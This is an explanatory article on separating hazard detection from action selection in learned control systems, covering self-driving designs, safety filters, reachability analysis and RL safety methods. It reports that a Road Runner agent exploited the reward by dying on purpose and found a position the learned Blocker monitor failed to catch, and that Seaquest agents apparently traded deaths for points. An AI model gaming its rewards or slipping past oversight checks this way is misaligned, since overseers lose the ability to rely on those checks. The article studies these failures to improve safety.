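# Separating hazard detection from action selection in learned control systems

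## What does it mean to separate hazard detection from action selection?

A learned control system operates a machine, such as a car or a drone, using rules derived at least partly from data. Its designers can use one model to turn sensor readings into actions, or they can split the job into two stages. In the split design, a classifier first detects whether a hazard is present, and a separate component, usually a planner or an optimiser, then selects an action in response. Most experience with both approaches comes from self-driving cars, where engineers have been building them since the late 1980s.

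A car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a person who stands at the kerb, 20 metres ahead, facing the road. In a divided system, the first stage turns the camera image into a human-readable description: pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, half a metre from the lane, probability of stepping out 0.3. The second stage uses only that description to compare the expected loss of each possible action (hold speed, ease off, brake hard, move over). A single network maps the image directly to a steering angle and a brake command, and nothing requires it to describe the hazard or compare actions along the way. If the car slows down, the brake command is the only outward sign that the person affected the network's output.

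Safety requirements can be divided in the same way. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019), a paper on proving properties of perception software, splits the requirement that a car not run over pedestrians into two parts. The car must detect all pedestrians, and it must avoid all the pedestrians it has detected. The first part is harder to state exactly, because nobody has a complete description of what a pedestrian looks like in every weather and from every camera angle.

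### The vocabulary

A *hazard* is a situation that can lead to harm unless the controller acts suitably. A *hazard detector* is a classifier that outputs whether a situation or proposed action is hazardous, or the probability that it is. Many real detectors only find objects and leave a later step to determine whether they are dangerous. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describe one module that finds vehicles anywhere in the image and another that responds only to vehicles in a dangerous position, such as immediately in front.

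A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that a controller uses to turn observations into actions. In a *separated design*, a hazard detector passes its output to a separate stage that chooses the action. An *end-to-end design* uses one model, trained as a whole, to turn sensor data into actions or planned paths. A *checked end-to-end design* adds a separate component that can reject or replace the action the model proposes.

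*Supervised learning* means training on examples that carry the right answer, such as images in which people have marked every pedestrian. *Imitation* is a form of supervised learning in which the right answer is the recorded action of an expert, such as how a human driver steered. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which also changes the situations it goes on to learn from. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists credit for progress towards a goal and a penalty for collisions among the typical rewards in driving.

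Detectors make two kinds of mistake. A *miss* is a hazard that the detector does not report, and a *false alarm* is a report where there is no hazard. A *confusion matrix* counts both, by showing how often the detector gives each label to each true class. Suppose a detector processes 1,000 recorded approaches to people at the kerb, and in 50 of them the person really does step out:

| | Detector reports a hazard | Detector reports none |
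|---|---|---|
| **Person steps out** | 45 | 5 (misses) |
| **Person stays put** | 15 (false alarms) | 935 |

*Recall* is the share of real hazards that the detector reports, here 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. *Precision* is the share of reports that are correct, here 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent. Accuracy is less useful, because a detector that never reported anything would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for this one. If the detector gives probabilities, engineers can lower the threshold at which it raises an alarm, which usually means fewer misses but more false alarms.

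The table comes from an *open-loop test*, which scores outputs on recorded data. In a *closed-loop test*, the outputs affect what happens next. The difference matters for testing action selection. In a recording, a network can output far too little braking without causing harm, because the human driver had already stopped the car. Both kinds of test can also mislead because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations the system encounters in use and those in its training data.

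### Four ways to arrange the parts

The simplest way to separate hazard detection from action selection is to have a detector feed its output to a planner or controller. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the signed distance of the nose wheel from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers by that estimate. The same structure works if the network outputs a probability of danger instead. Engineers can read the distance estimate, check it against a measured distance, and retrain the network on labelled images without changing the controller. They can also test the controller alone by feeding it correct distances. Testing the network alone gives a distribution of sensor errors, but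 it doesn't show whether the aircraft will stay on the runway, because that depends on how those errors affect the controller and combine with other conditions.

In a second arrangement, a learned policy chooses the action and a detector can block it. The blocking component is usually called a *safety filter*, which passes safe proposed actions and replaces unsafe ones. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides it into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a rule for intervening, and a fallback policy. A *fallback action* is one reserved for hazards, such as braking to a stop. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the last resort, which must bring the vehicle to a "minimal-risk condition" in finite time while satisfying the safety constraints throughout.

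The monitor checks whether the controller can still avoid a crash. Hsu and colleagues define a safe set as a set of states from which the controller can avoid failure at all future times. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it has not collided yet, but it is already outside every safe set. The ideal filter is a function φ(x, u) of the current state x and the proposed action u. It returns u if u keeps the next state inside the largest safe set, and otherwise returns an action that does.

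One practical version, model predictive shielding, simulates the proposed action for one step and checks that the fallback would still work afterwards. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the person at the kerb, travelling at 14 metres per second. It can brake at 7 metres per second squared and runs its check every half second. Stopping takes v²/2a, or 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres. If the car held its speed, as the policy proposes, it would travel 7 metres before the next check and have 13 left, one too few to stop if the person stepped out. So the filter brakes now, with 6 metres to spare, even though the person has not moved.

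Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, one team could design the policy without considering safety, another could design the filter without knowing the task, and the combination would still perform as well as safety permits. They add that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest. The exact method works only up to about six continuous state variables, and neural-network approximations come without guarantees. With an approximate filter, engineers can still train the policy and the filter separately, inspect the filter's decisions, and test it alone on actions they know to be safe or unsafe, but they still can't see how the policy chooses its actions. The filter also depends on perception to supply the 20-metre figure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists up-to-date state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds among the conditions for a filter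 to work at all.

A single end-to-end model goes from sensor input to action in one network. The standard example is PilotNet, built at NVIDIA and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). Its nine layers take in one camera image and output the inverse of the turning radius. The team trained it to imitate human drivers, using data drawn from about 72 hours of driving, by minimising the squared difference between its steering and the driver's. The early layers were meant to pick out features and the later ones to steer, but the team warned that end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the two, so there is no detector to train or score by itself. Inspecting the model means looking at its internal activity, which showed the outline of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled any roads, and mostly noise for a picture of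 a forest.

Testing has to take in the whole. The NVIDIA team used a simulator that shifted recorded video to match the network's steering, and triggered a virtual intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. They charged six seconds for each intervention:

autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 seconds / elapsed seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds would give an autonomy score of 90 per cent. On a typical real drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. The result counts for more because it is closed-loop. But the team kept only lane-keeping in the training data, so the result is little evidence of how the system would respond to a person at the kerb.

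The fourth arrangement is meant to keep readable outputs inside a jointly trained model. UniAD, described in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), has modules that track road users, map lanes, forecast movements and predict which areas other road users will occupy, followed by a planner. The modules exchange learned vectors. The team trained the perception modules first, then everything together. UniAD is still end-to-end under the definition above, but people can inspect the tracks and forecasts and score each separately, as Hu and colleagues did on recorded drives. They also trained cut-down versions. A planner without the other tasks had an average collision rate of 0.77 per cent, against 0.43 per cent for the full system. These are open-loop figures, so "collision" means that a planned path overlapped with a recorded road user.

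UniAD's readable outputs, however, may not include everything its planner uses. The planner also draws directly on features it shares with the other modules, so information can reach it without appearing in any track or forecast. Hu and colleagues mention cases in which the planned path was reasonable even though the tracker had failed to detect objects, which makes it harder to explain the path from the tracks.

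### From ALVINN to the present

End-to-end driving dates back to at least the 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small network that took a 30-by-32 camera image and an 8-by-32 laser range image, passed them through 29 hidden units, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated road pictures. It then drove a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a metre per second. A hand-built vision system had driven with similar accuracy at twice the speed, but systems of that kind took many months to tune, while the network took half an hour to train.

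ALVINN did not handle hazards. When Pomerleau replaced the range finder's signal with a constant, obstacle-free one, the driving did not get noticeably worse. He left the tasks of stopping for obstacles and planning around them to future work. He did foresee that a network trained only to imitate accurate driving would never learn to recover from a mistake.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes systems divided into separate modules as the predominant approach since the 2004 Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The radio-controlled car DAVE, an end-to-end project of the same decade, averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings.

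*DeepDriving* (Chen, Seff and colleagues, 2015) contrasted "mediated perception", which recognises the objects in a scene and builds a model of the surroundings before choosing an action, with "behavior reflex", which maps an image straight to an action. It proposed an intermediate approach, in which a network estimates 13 quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a simple hand-written controller uses them to drive. In a racing game this system drove without collisions, while a reflex network trained in traffic often hit the car in front. However, the *DeepDriving* network had about 485,000 training images and the reflex network a little over 80,000, which weakens the comparison.

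PilotNet revived the end-to-end approach a year later, and the boundary between end-to-end and separated designs has become less clear since. In its retrospective, NVIDIA suggests that PilotNet could add safety as one layer in a system with other sensors and maps. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, but they apply it even to DeepDriving, whose controller was never trained. Under the definitions used here, DeepDriving is a separated design. Published results often need this kind of relabelling before they can be compared.

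### What the two sides claim

Arguments for separation tend to conflate several claims that could be true or false independently. One is that a separated system would injure fewer people than an end-to-end system doing the same driving. Another, made by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, is that engineers can establish a very low failure rate from far fewer examples if the system consists of meaningful parts. A third is that engineers can trace a bad decision to the part that caused it. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) grants modular systems this advantage, even though it proposes an end-to-end one. Whether the machine chooses better actions is a separate question, and it is mostly people who favor end-to-end systems who claim that advantage.

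The case for separation is that recognising danger and responding to it are different problems, with different data and different standards of proof. If people can interpret the detector's output, engineers can measure its performance before anyone gets hurt and examine what it detected after an accident. They can then improve the detector, or put a stricter planner behind it, without rebuilding the whole system.

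The case for end-to-end training is that people choose intermediate steps they can understand, and those steps may not help the system drive well. For this reason, Bojarski and colleagues expected a system that optimises every step together to perform better. They also expected it to be smaller. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that modular systems commonly represent each moving object as a three-dimensional box, so the planner cannot use information the box leaves out, such as which way a person at the kerb is looking.

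## Can a hazard be recognised without knowing what the controller will do?

Splitting a system into a hazard detector and a planner is most useful if engineers can build and test the detector without reference to the planner. This is difficult because how dangerous a situation is depends on what the machine can still do about it. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop, so it can avoid a person standing 18 metres ahead if it brakes immediately. If its controller takes 0.4 seconds to respond, the car travels 6 metres before it starts to slow down, needs 21 metres in total, and hits the person at about 24 km/h.

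Both cars' cameras record the same image at 18 metres, so a detector that reads only the image can't correctly determine for both cars whether they can still stop in time. It could correctly report a person 18 metres ahead in either car, but then the next stage has to determine whether that is dangerous.

### What the detector labels

A detector can label a state, a state together with a proposed action, or the chance of failure if a given policy stays in control. For the car that brakes without delay, the state is safe in the sense that some available action prevents the collision. That label holds whichever policy is driving, unless engineers alter the brakes, the tyres or the delay. Labelling a proposed action as well is more specific. Braking now is safe, but holding speed for another half second would leave only 10.5 metres to stop in. If the policy in control fails to brake for one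 pedestrian in ten, the chance of a collision is 10 per cent, even though a safe action exists. Retraining the policy would change that figure even if the road stayed the same.

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) defines the value of a state as the value of the best action available in it, so a detector that scores every action also scores the state. A detector that scores only states needs a model of what each action leads to before it can evaluate a proposed action.

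Predicting the chance of failure ties the detector most closely to the controller. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) builds such predictors for a simulated racing car and for a cart balancing a pole, both controlled directly from images. The predictor takes the last few images, since a single one doesn't show speed, and outputs the chance that the system will be safe a set number of steps later. Some predictors learn from recordings of one fixed controller. Others learn from images paired with the actions taken, which allows engineers to pool data from several controllers. Pooling reduces predictive power somewhat, but the predictor is no longer specific to one controller.

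A predicted chance is *calibrated* if, among cases given a 90 per cent chance of safety, about 90 per cent turn out safe. Mao and colleagues sorted held-out predictions into bins and compared each bin's average prediction with the share of its cases that were safe. They then bounded the gap at a chosen level of confidence using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error bounds from past errors. Over long horizons, they found it easier to predict a well-calibrated chance than a correct yes-or-no label. Calibrated chances suit a planner that can weigh probabilities. But the bound depends on validation data, so engineers who replace the controller need new data before they can rely on the bound.

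### Calculating the last safe moment

Control theorists have a way to label states without reference to any particular policy, called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*. It starts with a margin function l(x), which is positive when state x is acceptable and zero or negative when the system has failed. For the car, l is the gap to the person. Any plan of future actions produces a series of margins, and the smallest of them shows how close the plan comes to failure. The value of a state, V(x), is that smallest margin under the best possible plan. In steps of time, with f giving the next state after action u, this becomes

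V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

In words, a state is only as good as its present margin or the best state reachable from it, whichever is lower.

In the braking example, V is the gap minus the stopping distance, or 18 − 15 = 3 metres. The equation gives the same answer. If the car holds its speed for 0.2 seconds, it travels 3 metres and has exactly the 15 metres it needs to stop, so the next state has a value of 0. If it brakes instead, it travels 2.85 metres and slows to 13.5 metres per second. The gap is then 15.15 metres and the stopping distance 12.15, so the next state has a value of 3. Braking is the best action, and the equation takes the lower of its value, 3, and the present margin, 18, which gives 3. For the car with the slow controller, V is 18 − 21 = −3, which puts it in the set of states with no escape from failure, which *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*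 (Li, 2026) calls the *backward reachable tube*.

The calculation also has to allow for things outside the controller's power, such as wind, wet roads and other people. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat this as a game in which one player picks the control to avoid failure and the other picks the disturbance to cause it. The equation then takes the maximum over controls of the minimum over disturbances. The second player can respond to the first at every instant. Wind doesn't respond to a pilot, but the worst possible gust could still occur by chance, so the guarantee has to cover it. If wet patches can reduce braking to 6 metres per second squared, stopping takes up to 18.75 metres, V falls to −0.75, and even the car without the delay is in an unsafe state at 18 metres.

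A controller that only maximised V would be safe but mostly useless. In an example from *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), such a controller steers as far from the obstacles as it can and ignores the goal. A safety filter therefore usually does not change the policy's actions until V is close to zero, then switches to the action that maximises V.

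A *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, describe a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at each moment. It finds the action closest to the proposed one, subject to a limit on how fast the safety margin h may shrink:

minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

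The function α falls to zero as h does, so the system may approach the edge of the safe set but not cross it. Let h be the car's spare stopping distance in metres, and suppose that it may shrink at no more than h metres per second. When the person is 25 metres ahead, h is 10, and a policy that would otherwise hold its speed has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. At 18 metres, h is 3 and the required braking rises to 6 metres per second squared.

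Neither calculation uses the policy, so V does not depend on what the controller will do. It does depend heavily on what the controller can do, because it is calculated from a model of the dynamics, the range of available actions and a bound on the disturbances. A positive V also ensures safety only if there is a matching fallback action to take when the margin runs out.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The standard method computes V at every point of a grid covering the possible states, so the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to break systems with a suitable structure into smaller coupled parts, which made exact results possible for a ten-variable model of a hovering quadrotor.

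### Learning a safety filter from images

Grids are impractical for camera images, which have thousands of pixels and no list of state variables, and nobody has an equation for how sweets move inside an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces each part of the calculation with a learned one. Its *latent safety filter* uses a world model, a network trained on recorded images and actions. The world model compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that list. A classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed serves as the margin function. Reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions then estimates V, which identifies the states that lead to failure, along with a policy that maximises V.

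In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In a recorded failure lasting 28 steps, the classifier flagged only the last step, when the red blocks had fallen. The learned V flagged step 14, when they were starting to tip and the robot could no longer stop them from falling. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. With a rival filter that estimated the risk of a violation, blocks toppled in 28 per cent of runs. A stricter threshold lowered this to 22 per cent, but the robot then failed to finish the task in 70 per cent of runs.

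Nakamura and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car with only three state variables, so that they could compare its results with the exact answer. The image-based filter wrongly classed 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states in which the car could still avoid it. A version with access to the true state avoided it from 246.

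They then retrained the world model on data in which the car only ever went straight or turned left. The new filter classed states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape, although only the actions in the training data had changed. This matches the braking example, except that the controller was limited by its training data and the car itself could still turn right.

On a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 out of 15 to 4, and three of those four spilled a single sweet. The policy it was correcting had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it had not learned to avoid spills. The team also used the filter, without retraining, on a competent policy, which it did not impede, and on a person operating the arm remotely. This is good evidence that one detector can serve several controllers of the same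 machine. The filter worked with new colours of Skittles bag but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. It can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and the team offers no formal guarantee.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, studied what happens when a world model's predictions are wrong. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing latent filters intervened too late and the car crashed. One of these filters, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a state as unsafe when an ensemble of predictors disagrees about it. In the slippery zone, the predictors were all wrong but agreed with each other.

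Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows next. When recent errors are larger, it searches a wider region around the next predicted state for the lowest V. The team ran 480 trials on a real arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they fed the world model out-of-date images, the filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing method. Those trials replayed recorded motions, so no policy was responding to the interventions. The filter also widens its search only after an error appears in the images, which may be too late for a fast vehicle.

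Other work reduces what the filter has to learn. Li applied the method to a walking humanoid robot, but let the filter adjust only forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, leaving the joints to the existing controller. Combining a camera with a laser scanner produced fewer collisions than either sensor alone. Standard latent filters have a fixed definition of failure, so they must be retrained for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) instead trains one filter for many possible rules, and the user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid.

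### Checking a proposed action

A detector that sees the proposed action has less to work out, because it can examine what that action would do. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind in a checked end-to-end design for robot arms, where one model generates both commands and predicted video. The model proposes 16 commands, then generates rough images of what would happen if the arm carried them out. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, takes in those images along with the current camera views, the robot's state and the commands. It scores the risk of each command and of the whole sequence, and uses the highest score. If that score reaches a threshold, the arm retreats a little and the model proposes again. The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that takes 92.

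To get training data, the team altered expert motions so that some would go wrong, ran them in simulators and on a real arm, and labelled each one by what physically happened. Hazards included unintended contacts, dropped objects and a knife touching a hand, but failing at the task alone did not count. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous.

On 1,352 new examples, Safe-Guard caught 92.5 per cent of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1 per cent of the safe sequences. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe sequences passed, was 92.1 per cent over three training runs. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, reached 89.4 per cent. A monitor modelled on ContactGuard, an earlier system with its own separate world model, reached 87.9 per cent. General-purpose models did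 much worse on a smaller set of 300 questions, where GPT-6-Astra scored 72.5 per cent and Safe-Guard scored 94.2 per cent. The general-purpose models had neither the predicted images nor any examples to learn from. With richer inputs and a few examples, the best of them reached 81.0 per cent.

Shan and colleagues measured how much the detector depended on the action. Replacing the commands with those from a different example lowered balanced accuracy by 36.8 points, while replacing the robot's state lowered it by 15.6. Predicted images helped mainly when they showed the result of the commands under review, adding 4.8 points over the current views alone. Images of what the policy would normally do next added only 1.1. The benefit was greatest for slips and falls, which are hard to predict from the commanded positions.

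The closed-loop results are more important, since a retreat changes what the policy does next. In 400 paired simulated trials, Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent. The ContactGuard-style monitor, set to reject as many proposals, left hazards in 15.3 per cent, and Safe-Guard without predicted images left them in 16.8 per cent. A smaller experiment, in scenes with randomised conditions, tested whether the arm was safer simply because more of its proposals were rejected. Rejecting proposals at random reduced hazards only from 27.5 to 25.0 per cent, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 10.0 per cent. A perfect detector, which rejected exactly the hazardous proposals, still left 3.8 per cent. On a real arm, Safe-Guard cut staged hazards from 43 in 60 runs to 6, with 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles.

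Safe-Guard depends more on the task and the policy than these figures show. On four unfamiliar tasks its balanced accuracy dropped to 75.9 per cent, although it still reduced hazardous trials from 29.8 to 17.3 per cent. It doesn't read the policy's internal features, but the team retrained it before using it with a second policy, where hazards fell from 25.8 to 11.3 per cent. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, found similarly uneven results with a learned safety critic that scores actions for a frozen policy. The critic cut the collision rate from 70 per cent to zero on an arm-reaching task, but only from 65 to 41 per cent in a large maze.

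WAtcher's test also differs from reachability because its 300 questions are about whether a hazardous event will occur within about a second, or whether an object will fall within half a second of its release. If a car held 15 metres per second towards a person 18 metres ahead, it would not reach them within one second, so the action would count as safe by that standard, even though the car would then have only 3 metres in which to stop. A short window is reasonable for a slow arm that can halt almost at once, but a detector for a car has to account for whether the car can still avoid a collision after the window ends.

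### Adding a filter after training

Even a filter that makes no mistakes changes which situations the policy encounters. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model in simulation, their filter prevented many failures but left more tasks unfinished. They point out that the policy had to resume after an intervention, which it had never been trained to do.

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, worked out how serious this can get for a policy that imitates an expert. Their filter allows an action only if the car could still stay safe afterwards, whatever the other drivers do. In their example, the expert always keeps a steady distance from the vehicle in front. The imitator occasionally drifts out of position, first into a state that is still safe and then into an unsafe one, from which it has learned to recover. If engineers add the filter after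 training, it blocks the move into the unsafe state, and the only action left takes the car onto the side strip. The imitator has no data on how to get back from there, so the car never crashes but stays on the side strip permanently.

The remedy is to keep the filter in place during training, so that the policy learns to avoid such dead ends or recover from them. Let ε measure how far the imitator's mix of states and actions is from the expert's, T the number of steps, and c the largest possible cost of one step. With the filter in training, the imitator's total cost differs from the expert's by at most 2εTc. With a filter added afterwards, the difference can grow in proportion to εT². Doubling the length of the drive therefore doubles the first bound and quadruples the second. These are worst-case results, and the comparison assumes a similarly small ε in both cases. That assumption may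 favour training with the filter, since according to the paper the filter can make training less stable.

In practice, it made little difference whether the filter was used in training or added later. Geiger and Straehle tested both versions on recordings of motorway traffic, with the other vehicles following their recorded paths. Two unfiltered imitators crashed or left the road in 11 and 13 per cent of runs, and the filtered ones never did. The average distance from the human driver's recorded position was between 0.57 and 0.60 with the filter in training, 0.59 or 0.60 with the filter added later, and 0.44 or 0.47 without a filter. Filtering therefore reduced accuracy far more than adding the filter late did. These distances cover only four seconds of driving, which gives an error that grows quadratically little time to build up.

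Cosner and colleagues train an end-to-end policy to copy an expert that obeys a barrier condition with a margin. They prove that the copy will stay within a slightly enlarged safe set if there are training examples close to every part of the safe set's boundary, the copying error is small, and the network's output changes smoothly with the state. They demonstrate the method only in simulation, on a pendulum and a car on a track. The resulting policy needs no filter when it runs, but it gives engineers no separate detector to inspect. Training with the filter and keeping it at run time preserves a detector they can inspect, though a team that later changes the filter may have to retrain the policy.

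## Does a supervised hazard detector make reinforcement learning safer?

Imitation learning starts from an expert who already avoids most hazards. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to discover that an action is disastrous by taking it, or one much like it, and receiving a bad reward. Those mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but even a few can do serious damage with a real car or robot.

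The agent may also forget what it learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with a simple game in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it goes over the edge. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each action. It quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training its policy collapsed into always climbing, and it fell again. A large penalty for falling doesn't solve the problem, because it has no effect once the training data no longer includes falls. A separate classifier could help because it can keep training on past disasters even when new ones are rare.

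### Imitating a person who intervenes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents to play video games from screen images without a single catastrophe during training. They used a checked end-to-end design. At first, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and checked the agent's proposed actions. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team recorded each image, the proposed action and whether the person had intervened.

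They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict the person's interventions, and set its alarm threshold low to avoid misses. After that, the Blocker replaced the person and checked actions for as long as the agent played.

The team tested three Atari games, choosing catastrophes that an overseer could avert at the last moment. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With about four and a half hours of human oversight, followed by 12 to 24 hours under the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

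For comparison, the team trained agents that received the penalties but could still carry out the catastrophic actions. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate never approached zero. The team traced this to forgetting. Even after mastering Pong, the blocked agent proposed a catastrophic action about 10 times per 1,000 episodes. The rate dropped to 3 per 1,000 when the team stopped updating the network, and to zero when they also had the agent always take its most probable action. While the network was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

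Road Runner was harder because an agent could score more by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than it could on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. Images of that position looked unlike the others, and the Blocker did not block the actions. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The team then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Wrong labels therefore seem to have caused much of the failure.

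Human time is the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds, a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days. Training a detector by watching an agent therefore takes longer if the agent is safer at the start. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or consulting the person only in unfamiliar situations. The choice of agent also affects the quality of the data. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), a blocker trained while overseeing an agent with a model of its environment was, on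 average, about 20 per cent more accurate than one trained on an agent without a model.

### Subtracting the danger from the reward

A detector can also influence training without blocking anything. In the "intrinsic fear" method of Lipton and colleagues, each catastrophe supplies its own labels. The algorithm stores the last k states before the catastrophe as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. A classifier F then trains on equal numbers of each, so danger makes up half of its examples however rarely the agent now meets it. The Q-network learns to predict a target from which the algorithm has subtracted the classifier's output:

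target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, the second term is the value of the best action in the next state s′, and F(s′) is the predicted chance that s′ leads to a catastrophe within k steps. The factor λ scales the penalty.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger state at most a share ε of the time, an agent that learns the best policy for the penalised reward loses at most λε in average reward. In their Atari experiments they set λ to 0.5, so with ε at 0.01 the loss is at most 0.005. In the hill game they set λ to 40, so the guarantee is much weaker, and with the same ε the loss could be as high as 0.4.

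In the hill game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, some agents did badly when k was 5 because the pole was already beyond saving five steps before it fell, so the team used 20 instead. The danger labels are useful only if they include states from which the agent can still avoid failure.

The Atari results were less consistent. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored more and died less. In Freeway, they learned to play, while an ordinary network scored nothing in the time available. In Seaquest, they scored more but died about as often, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the policy was trading deaths for points. A penalty still allows that trade, whereas blocking the action prevents it. Intrinsic fear also can't make the first stage of training safe, because the classifier gets its danger labels only from catastrophes that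 have already happened.

Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, combined blocking with a penalty on a simulated three-lane motorway. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the experiment did not test perception. A hand-written rule replaced any action that left too small a gap. A network trained on past driving also predicted the next few states, and the policy lost reward if any of them broke the rule. Across 3,000 test runs, adding the predictor led to significantly fewer collisions than the rule alone, but some remained, and the team considers even one unacceptable.

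### Safety critics and recovery policies

A *safety critic* estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure at any later time. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one from a signal I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

This is only partly supervised learning. The labels mark only failures, and for every other state the critic learns from its own estimate one step later. The discount γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of distant failures. If γ is 0.9, an action certain to cause failure in five steps scores 0.9⁵, or 0.59. An action certain to cause failure in 22 steps scores just under 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 would miss it. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) found that the accuracy of such a critic depended heavily on the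 threshold, and proposed learning the reachability value from the previous section instead.

SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, first trains the critic and a policy where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. When the agent moves to a riskier task, the critic rules out any action that scores above the threshold. The critic has to estimate risk under the policy it restrains. If it learned from an agent acting at random, it would rate even a cautious action as dangerous, because reckless ones would follow.

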